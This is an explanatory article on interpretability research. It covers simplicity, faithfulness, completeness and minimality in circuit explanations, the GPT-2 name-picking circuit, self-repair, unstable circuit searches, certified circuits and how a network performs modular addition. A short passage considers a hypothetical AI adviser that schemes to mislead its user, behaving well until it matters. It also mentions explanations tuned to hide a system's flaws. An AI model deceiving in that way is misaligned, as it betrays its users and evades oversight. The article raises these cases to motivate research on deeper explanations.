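# Simplicity and completeness in explanations of neural networks

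## What makes an explanation of a network simple, faithful or complete

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose details come from training on data, so even the people who build one generally do not know how it performs a given task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a trained network for the steps that produce a behaviour. A large network performs billions of small calculations to produce a single word, so an explanation short enough to read usually leaves some of them out. Researchers therefore ask whether an explanation is simple, whether it matches what the network does, whether anything is missing from it, and whether everything in it is necessary.

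### What a network computes

A language model is a network that takes in text and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The text enters as lists of numbers, which pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, applies a simple rule and passes the results on. The numbers it multiplies by are the network's parameters, or weights, which start out random. During training, the network predicts the next token in one snippet of text after another, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters after each attempt to make the right token slightly more likely. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, this cycle repeats trillions of times.

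The smallest part with a name of its own is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and puts the total through a fixed rule. With the rule "if the total is negative, give zero", the calculation is

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant that training also sets. The output for a particular text is the neuron's activation. An attention head does a different job. For each word, it works out how much weight to give every earlier word, and it copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that Wang, Variengien and colleagues took apart in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

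Anyone with the code can identify a network's neurons and attention heads, but features are harder to locate. A feature is a property of the input or of the coming output that the network represents, such as "this is about Texas", and it may not correspond to any single neuron. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers have to posit both and then look for evidence. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name.

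The main test of such a claim is ablation, which means switching off part of the network, or replacing its activity with a neutral value, to see what changes. The crudest method sets the part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network depend on a typical level of activity. They instead used the part's average activity over similar sentences. Averaging removes information that varies between the sentences, such as which name a head is passing along, but keeps information they share, such as the fact that it is a name.

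### Four standards and how they come apart

Suppose a visitor asks what keeps the lights on in a hospital. "The city grid" is a simple answer, and on an ordinary day it is faithful, because the grid alone powers the lights. But it is incomplete, because a diesel generator in the basement starts when the grid fails. A visitor who relied on this answer would wrongly expect the wards to go dark if the grid cable were cut. Adding the generator and its starter switch would complete the answer. A wiring diagram of the whole building would also be complete, but it would not be minimal, because it would include the lifts and the kitchen, which have nothing to do with the question.

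Wang and colleagues gave definitions that are still in use. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model does, complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant. Quanta Magazine describes an "emergent self-repair" that researchers observed when they deactivated one part of a model and other parts took over its function. A complete circuit therefore has to include parts that matter only when others fail. A circuit passes Wang and colleagues' test of completeness if it and the full model still behave alike after an experimenter removes the same parts from both, whichever parts those are. Nobody can run that test in full on any but a small circuit, because 30 parts already allow more than a billion different removals. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) calls completeness "computationally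 intractable".

Some measures are easier to compute. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a language model built as a test bed for this kind of research, scores a circuit with two ratios. The first is the probability that the circuit alone gives the expected word, divided by the probability that the full model gives it. A perfect circuit scores 1. The second is the probability that the model gives the word after the circuit is ablated, again divided by the full model's probability. A perfect circuit scores 0. For a prompt where the expected word was "eat", a circuit of 11 neurons scored 0.95 and 0.2. The model without those neurons still gave the word a fifth of its usual probability, so something outside the circuit was probably contributing, which the first ratio alone would not have shown.

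Even faithfulness scores need careful interpretation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* points out that agreement between a circuit and the model on a single input is weak evidence that the two follow the same procedure. Also, replacing the activity of everything outside a circuit changes the circuit's inputs, so the score measures its performance in an artificial setting. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines pairs of equal-sized circuits in which the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on held-out tests of behaviour.

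Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps match as well. An explanation can have the first without the second, just as someone who wrongly believes that a battery powers a hospital can still correctly expect its lights to be on.

Simplicity is the least settled of the four. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by the same two researchers, separates three measures of it: the number of entities an explanation mentions, the length of its description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Counting entities is the most natural measure for a circuit diagram but also the least reliable, because an intricate entity counts the same as a trivial one. A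 diagram of ten attention heads in GPT-2 small looks simple, but each head contains nearly 200,000 weights.

Making an explanation smaller can also make it less faithful. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In that study, a circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin on the task. A set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, but an explanation with that many heads is no longer sparse. It also doesn't match the full model's behavior, and its better performance suggests that some of the parts left out had been making the model worse at the task.

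### Between the full trace and the one-sentence summary

A record of every calculation that a network performs on a given input is an explanation that omits nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation". Such a record exists for every network and every input, and it amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output. It describes the network only at the level of its implementation, the lowest level at which one can describe a computing system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not recommend it, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

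A list of every operation a network performs would be too long for a person to check. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture. A reader who checked one operation per second without sleeping would need more than 300 years, and would then know about only that one input. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a language model from late 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 56,000 times as many as ResNet. Quanta Magazine remarks of a model's parameters and activations that "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation", since a person could hardly use them to predict the response to a new prompt.

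A one-sentence summary is the other extreme. A well-known example is that a network that sorted pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies labeled a picture a wolf because there was snow in it. This explanation takes two seconds to read and exposes a serious fault, but it leaves out how the network detects snow, what else in the picture affected the label, and what happens when a husky stands in a snowfield next to a wolf.

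Gilpin and colleagues described a general trade-off between interpretability and completeness. In their usage, an explanation is interpretable if a person can understand it, and it becomes more complete as it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. (Their "completeness" combines accuracy and coverage, which circuit researchers now measure separately.) They held that the most accurate explanations are hard to read and that the most readable ones often lack predictive power. They concluded that researchers should judge a method by how much completeness it offers at each degree of readability, and should let users ask for more detail. The severity of the trade-off presumably varies. A short description can cover much of a very regular computation, and for some small networks researchers can prove how much a shorter explanation loses.

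They added that it is unethical to offer a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations, and worse if someone has optimised the description to hide undesirable traits of the system. They drew on Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017). Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it is as faithful to the underlying model as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that faithfulness to suit the user's expectations, knowledge or patience. Cutting a decision tree (a branching list of yes-or-no questions) from 40 levels to 10 so that people can follow it makes the explanation persuasive in this sense, even if the intention is good.

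Herman worries that if researchers use human ratings to decide which explanations are good, the field will drift towards explanations that please people, without anyone having chosen that. People tend to trust and understand explanations that fit what they already believe, so methods that produce such explanations will score well, journals will publish them and other researchers will copy them. Herman proposes first producing the most faithful explanation and testing it against the model, then simplifying it openly. The paper reports no experiments, but some later evidence is consistent with its argument. The experiments in *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think* produced simple explanations for items that people found complex to label, so a short explanation doesn't show that the case was easy. The simpler explanations also did not necessarily match the reasons people gave.

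The philosopher John Zerilli takes the other side in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. He argues that people can often judge whether an automated decision was justified from an explanation that is brief and lets them predict what the system will do. When a city council bans tall buildings, the two or three considerations that moved the majority are far more useful than scans of the councillors' brains would be. If that standard is good enough for officials, Zerilli argues, it should by default be good enough for the machines that replace them. The wolf classifier fits this account well, because people need only the word "snow" to reject its decision.

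Zerilli accepts that such explanations may misdescribe the mechanism. Suppose a program that predicts reoffending uses age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data, and an explanation cites race. Zerilli grants that this is somewhat misleading but still finds it valuable so long as it predicts the scores. A prisoner who wants to appeal might agree, but an engineer who wants to repair the program would look for a race input that does not exist. Zerilli allows that people need deeper explanations for purposes like the engineer's, such as preventing malfunctions and improving performance, and also when a brief explanation predicts badly or a system relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of.

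Zerilli's defence concerns classifiers and assumes that they are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. That assumption is less safe for newer systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider an AI adviser that may be scheming to mislead its user. A good record of past predictions offers little assurance in that case, because the system could behave well until it matters. Brief explanations that track behaviour are therefore better suited to appealing against a parole score than to searching for hidden aims.

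### What readers gain from a fuller explanation

Both Herman and Zerilli make assumptions about what people do with explanations. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested this in a small study. They built a program that recommended songs and gave 17 people, none with a background in computer science, up to eight recommendations each, with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the program had chosen it.

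The researchers varied the soundness and completeness of the explanations. Soundness, or "nothing but the truth", is how much of what an explanation says is true of the program. Completeness, or "the whole truth", is how much of the program the explanation describes. The program actually chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees, and it chose artists by finding 15 listeners with similar taste. Each participant got one of four versions of the explanation.

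| Version | Account of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Program's confidence | Overview of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One simplified tree | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A rule with one feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

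On a scale from 0 to 10 for how well participants understood the program, readers of the first version had three of the four highest scores, while most readers of the medium version scored near the bottom. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the first version to overwhelm people and the medium one to strike the right balance. Participants given explanations with high soundness but low completeness were also among those who understood least. The two groups with the most complete explanations found reading them more worth the effort than the other groups did.

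Oversimplification also made some readers distrust the explanations. The group that read the one-feature rule understood the program second best on average, but it included the three people who trusted their explanations least. One of them could not see why the sheet kept mentioning loudness and nothing else. These readers correctly sensed that the rule was too crude, but mistakenly concluded that the explanations were also leaving things out.

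The study had only four or five people in each group, so it can suggest such patterns but hardly establish them. The program it explained was also not a neural network. The study's "complete" explanations were far from a full trace, since the sheet on song choice showed only four of the 100 trees. The result supports giving more detail, within the limits of what people can read. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a more recent user study, suggests that delivery matters too. People who could open up the detail step by step took in much more of it, with a mental load close to that of people who read summaries. Showing the same detail all at once brought no consistent benefit. Users still found summaries the most comfortable, which is the preference that worried Herman.

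In the music study, Kulesza and colleagues asked participants separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important. The two answers differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale, even among people whose explanations were strong in one respect and weak in the other. It seems that readers cannot easily tell from an explanation whether something is missing, which bears directly on explanations of networks.

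Even when experiments show that part of an explanation of a network is right, it is a mistake to conclude from this that the explanation is complete. If researchers ablate an attention head and the behaviour fails, they have good evidence that the head matters. If they run a circuit by itself and get the right answer, they have good evidence that the circuit can produce the behaviour. Neither result rules out a second circuit that does the same thing, or a part that becomes active only when another stops working.

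## The circuit by which GPT-2 picks a name, and what it leaves out

Much of what researchers know about such hidden alternatives comes from one small grammatical task. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues, who call the task indirect object identification, asked whether the model does something like this and which attention heads are responsible.

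### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and compared the model's logits for the two names. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, called the logit difference, averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

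The researchers traced the heads involved using a method called path patching. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence, but along one route, such as from a given head to the output, they replaced what the head sent with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, the route had been carrying information that the task needs. They began with the heads that act directly on the output, then looked for heads that influence those, and worked back to the early layers.

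They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes. In the labels below, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. A head "attends to" a word when it gives that word a large weight. In the example sentence, the heads work as follows:

1. At the second "John", three Duplicate Token Heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend to the first "John" and mark the name as a repeat.
2. Two Previous Token Heads (2.2 and 4.11) and four Induction Heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) detect the repeat by another route. The Previous Token Heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went". The Induction Heads, which look for whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, use that information to link the second "John" to the first.
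3. At the end of the sentence, four S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for "subject") pick up this signal and steer later heads away from "John".
4. Three Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy the name to the output.
5. Two Negative Name Mover Heads (10.7 and 11.10) do the reverse, lowering the score of the name they attend to.
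6. Eight Backup Name Mover Heads (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) matter mainly when the Name Movers are out of action.

Wang and colleagues tested several of these descriptions separately. When they fed a Name Mover the model's internal representation of a name, that name was among the head's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-Inhibition Heads send two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for its position in the sentence. The position signal contributes about 2.3 to the logit difference and the name signal about 1.0. When they inverted both signals, the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

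If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, it should make more mistakes when the text repeats both names. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting "Mary had a good day" into the middle of the text, and the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. When they inserted an extra mention of "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

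The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, but most of them matter only at one place in the sentence. Counting each head at each position separately, the circuit is 1.1% of the total. With all other heads ablated, the logit difference falls by 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance. That figure also depends on the layers of neurons that alternate with the attention layers, which Wang and colleagues left intact throughout and which the explanation does not describe. Ablating any one of these layers except the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first destroyed the behaviour.

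### The completeness test

Let M be the full model and C the circuit, and let F(C) be the average logit difference when the heads in C work normally and all others are ablated. C is faithful if |F(C) − F(M)| is small. It is complete if

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small for every subset K of C. Here C∖K is the circuit without the parts in K, and M∖K is the model without them. Wang and colleagues call this quantity the incompleteness score.

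A network might have two heads, A and B, that can each supply the right name alone. Performance is 1 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. A researcher who finds only A might propose it as the whole circuit.

| Proposed circuit C | Parts removed (K) | F(C∖K) | F(M∖K) | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
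| A and B | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With nothing removed, the test is the same as the faithfulness test, and a circuit containing only A passes it perfectly. Removing A leaves that circuit empty, while the model still has B, and the resulting score of 1 shows that the circuit is incomplete. A circuit containing both heads passes the test whichever heads are removed.

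The same network shows why minimality is awkward to test. Removing either A or B alone from the two-head circuit changes nothing, so testing one head at a time would make both look superfluous. Wang and colleagues therefore count a part as necessary if removing it matters after some other set of parts has been removed. A meets this definition because removing it matters once B is gone. All 26 heads in the name circuit passed this test, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

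Completeness was harder to establish. Wang and colleagues could try only a sample of the possible removals. When they removed random subsets and then whole classes of heads, the circuit's performance stayed close to the model's. They then used a greedy search to build up K one head at a time, always choosing the head that most worsened the score. This produced scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their own strictest test. The damaging sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common.

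A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, was more faithful than the full circuit, with a faithfulness gap of only 0.1 against 0.46. But removing a class of heads, such as the Name Movers, from both the model and the simple circuit left the model performing much better. The simple and full circuits scored about equally badly under the greedy search, so adding the backup heads fixed the gaps that researchers knew to look for, but not those that only an automatic search could find.

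### Backup heads, negative heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any Name Movers. They ablated all three at once and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Using path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads supplying the name. They kept the eight strongest that did not already belong to another class, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. The name "backup" describes what these heads do after the ablation, not a shared mechanism. In the intact model, four resemble Name Movers, two attend equally to both names, and two favour "John".

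The negative heads had appeared earlier, when patching 10.7 or 11.10 made the model better at the task. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model less confident, which lowers its loss when it is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general job, not specific to names. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour a second "love", and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

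McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explains by deleting everything else the head does. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from deleting the head's entire direct effect on the output. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the effect, and 88.1% on the texts where the head matters most. They do not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly, but few parts of a language model have an explanation tested on such a wide range of text. A researcher who studied only the name task would see only that the head makes the right answer less likely.

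Copy suppression also explains 39% of the self-repair, or recovery after damage, that McDougall and colleagues measured on the name task. When the Name Movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have nothing to suppress, so they stop lowering the score for "Mary". The backup heads use a different mechanism. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them, cannot be the only cause of self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suggested it as the cause, but McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in models trained without it.

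Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text and in several families of models. They measured how much a head directly adds to the logit of the correct next token, then ablated the head and measured how much that logit fell. If a head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed this self-repair, though it was usually partial and varied a great deal between tokens. On some tokens the model did better without the head.

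Some of this repair involves no backup part. Before a model computes its final scores, a normalisation step divides its activity by a measure of the activity's size. Ablating a head often reduces this size, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of self-repair. Some repair also comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and stop doing so once the output disappears. Ablation therefore understates the importance of a part whose loss the network can make up for, and ranking heads by the damage their removal does will place some of them too low.

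### Why automatic searches disagree

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Later researchers automated the search, usually looking for edges, the connections between components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) presents a widely used method that estimates, for every edge at once, how much the output would change if that edge carried activity from a corrupted sentence, such as one with a different name. The researcher keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. They warned that a circuit can share most of its components with a known circuit and still be unfaithful.

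Such searches have trouble with redundant components. Chen, Zhu and colleagues explain the problem with logic gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Heads A and B in the two-head network form an OR gate, because either is enough. Most searches start from a working model, corrupt one edge at a time, and discard those that make no difference. Corrupting A changes nothing because B still works, so the search discards A. Corrupting B then makes the output fail, so the search keeps B. In the opposite order, it would have kept A instead. Methods that score each edge while the rest of the model is intact may find neither head.

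Chen, Zhu and colleagues propose also running the search in reverse, starting from a corrupted model and restoring its edges one at a time. Restoring either A or B brings the answer back, so this search finds both. It fails on AND gates, where each part is useless without the other, but the ordinary search handles those well. Combining the two searches recovers both kinds of gate. They report that in GPT-2 small, OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function, whereas AND gates tend to join paths with different functions.

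Besides OR gates, another reason two searches might return different circuits is that the model may not use one mechanism for the whole task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some changed the grammar, for example from active to passive. Others added a third person or replaced names with single letters. In three models, including GPT-2 small, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a test as a failure if the circuit did worse than the tested variant's own circuit by more than chance would explain.

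| Task | Pairs where both circuits transferred | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of name-task variants had circuits that transferred in both directions. Across the whole study, transfer failed in both directions in seven cases. These cases are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms, because success in one direction could mean that one circuit contains the other. Circuits for repeated sequences always transferred, so rewording a task does not always change the circuit.

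Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can score well on faithfulness even when it is such a mixture. They tested circuits in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with every edge corrupted. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single search on an equal mix of the two tasks returned a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. Someone who saw only the combined diagram and its scores might have taken it for one mechanism. Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the examples into groups that seem to use similar edges, then finding a circuit for each group.

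### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even for the same task, a search can find very different circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for the name task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each picked the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Over 20 runs with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in every circuit when the runs started from different random settings.

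Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that these circuits are all active in the model's normal operation, unlike backup heads, which do little until something else fails. But in their own removal test, deleting either circuit cut the model's accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges were still in place. If the circuits were independent alternatives, like heads A and B, accuracy should have held up. The shared edges may be essential to both circuits, or the rest of the network may interfere once one circuit is gone.

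Some of the variety arises because the circuits had to meet a weak standard. They only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, which is much less demanding than reproducing the model's predictions. Chen, Jin and colleagues compared the two requirements in a separate test with another search method. The least similar pair of circuits shared 34% of their edges when circuits had to match the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, and 6.4% when they only had to get the name right.

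Their smallest circuit picks the right name 86.7% of the time with only three edges, which run from the input to the first layer of neurons, then to head 10.7, and then to the output. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of the right name in the intact model. With its other inputs set to zero, the head presumably attends to every word equally, so it suppresses "John" twice and "Mary" only once. That would be enough to solve most of the sentences, but it hardly explains how GPT-2 normally solves them.

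The analyst's choices also affect the result. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches on three tasks and three models, changing one thing at a time. They measured overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in either circuit. The average overlap was 0.56 when they redrew the examples at random from the same dataset, and about 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. One cause of the differences is that an edge's effect varies between sentences. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its average when they measured the effect exactly, and the variation was greater when they used fast estimates.

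Changing the search settings could leave almost no overlap between circuits. In one comparison on the name task, a circuit had an overlap of 0.07 with the most typical one. However, the circuits in that comparison had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so they were poor explanations. A more worrying result comes from a task in which the model had to complete a span of years with a later year. Two circuits for that task had an overlap of 0.09, although each disagreed with the model on only about 20% of inputs. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the search on redrawn data, report how much the circuits vary, and disclose any finding that appears only under particular settings.

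The size of a circuit depends on how faithful the analyst requires it to be. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured this on the name task in two versions of GPT-2 small. One had been given some further ordinary training, and the other the same amount of adversarial training, which adds disturbances to the inputs to cause mistakes. Both picked the right name more than 99% of the time.

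| Faithfulness required | Edges needed, ordinary training | Edges needed, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi tried only certain sizes, so the true thresholds may be somewhat lower. Even so, in the ordinary model a circuit with 3% of the edges reaches 85% faithfulness, while reaching 95% takes about half the network. It would therefore be misleading to say that GPT-2 does this task with a small circuit without saying how faithful the circuit is. The 85% target used by Hanna and colleagues, and since adopted by others, lies just below the point where the required circuit size starts to rise steeply. This steep rise is not inevitable, since it doesn't occur in the other model.

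### What certified circuits guarantee

Some researchers have responded to this instability by building guarantees into the search. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the dependence on examples. Its method deletes examples at random, runs an ordinary search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes an edge in the circuit if the search selects that edge in more than a set share of the runs, and excludes it if the search rejects it as consistently. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the edge out of the circuit.

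The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, every edge ruled in or out would stay that way after any r changes to the set of examples, where a change adds, deletes or replaces one. If each example has probability p of deletion and the required share of runs is τ, then

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the values that Anani and colleagues used for image classifiers, r is 1. Deleting more examples in each run allows a larger r, and with large datasets they reached r = 59. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit had 58% fewer edges than the ordinary one and still picked the right name every time.

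This guarantee covers changes to the examples, but not to the search method or settings, and Anani and colleagues warn against reading certified circuits as complete accounts of a model. The method could even make a circuit less complete. In the two-head network, if the search picked A in half of the runs and B in the other half, neither would reach the required share, so the certified circuit would omit both.

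In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use software that can prove statements about a network for a whole continuous range of values, whereas ordinary tests check only a sample. They can guarantee that a circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the model's for every small change to given inputs. They can also guarantee that it stays close whatever values the parts outside the circuit take, within a specified range. The second guarantee addresses the complaint that a circuit's score depends on the analyst's choice of replacement values.

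On four image datasets, circuits from an ordinary search met the guarantee about inputs in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. Circuits from the provable search always met it and were only slightly larger. But for one set of small colour pictures, the provable search took about 50 minutes per circuit, while the ordinary search took a quarter of a second. Hadad and colleagues worked with small vision networks, and current verification software cannot handle the largest models.

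They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate the differences with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts. Part v₁ outputs x₂, while v₂ and v₃ output x₁. Parts v₄ and v₅ output 1 when the two inputs differ and 0 otherwise, and v₆ always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of its parts output 1, and 0 otherwise. Because v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the network's output always equals x₂.

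| Kind of minimality | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is indispensable | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂ and v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂ and v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ passes a check that removes one part at a time, even though v₂ and v₃ could be removed together. Niels and Iván, who critiqued Wang and colleagues' criteria during a research training programme, found the same weakness in that minimality test. In their example, one node does the task and two others always output +1 and −1. Removing either of the two spoils the result, so the test counts both as necessary, although their outputs cancel out. An unfaithful circuit also automatically fails the completeness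 test, so a circuit with the useful node and only the +1 node counts as incomplete until the +1 node is removed.

A search that removes one part at a time will reach a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined guarantees have this property under certain conditions, but the ordinary measure of faithfulness lacks it. Wang and colleagues' 13-head circuit matched GPT-2's logit difference more closely than the 26-head circuit that contains it, because some of the added heads lower the right answer's score.

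Requiring a circuit to be minimal can also make it incomplete. In the two-head network, head A alone is cardinally minimal, because it does the task and no smaller circuit could. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore leave out B, however rigorous its proofs are. If an engineer then disables A to stop the behaviour, the behaviour will continue.

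## How networks add numbers: one algorithm or many partial rules

Finding the parts of a network that matter for a task does not show what those parts compute. Even for addition, where the right answers are known, published explanations range from one trigonometric formula to a collection of separate rules in hundreds of neurons. Some of these explanations describe the same model.

### The Clock and the Pizza

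Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113. The network had one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the possible sums, and it eventually learned to answer nearly all the others.

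From the weights, they worked out that the network places each number on a circle. It stores a number a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point at angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. The network then combines the two numbers using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

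sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

which give the point at the sum of the two angles. Finally, it scores every candidate answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On a 12-hour clock face with k = 1, each hour is 30°. Ten o'clock is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and three o'clock is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The identities give 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which are the coordinates of one o'clock, at 30°. Candidate 1 scores 1, candidate 2 scores 0.87, and candidate 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

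With 113 numbers on a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998, so the two would be hard to tell apart. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. The five waves peak together only at the right answer. If they had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account. A weighted sum of the five waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. They then replaced the activity of 433 neurons with fitted formulas, leaving unchanged the other 79, which did not fit a single frequency as well. The loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose by only 3%. Deleting everything in the logits except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the deleted parts had been slightly harming the network's predictions.

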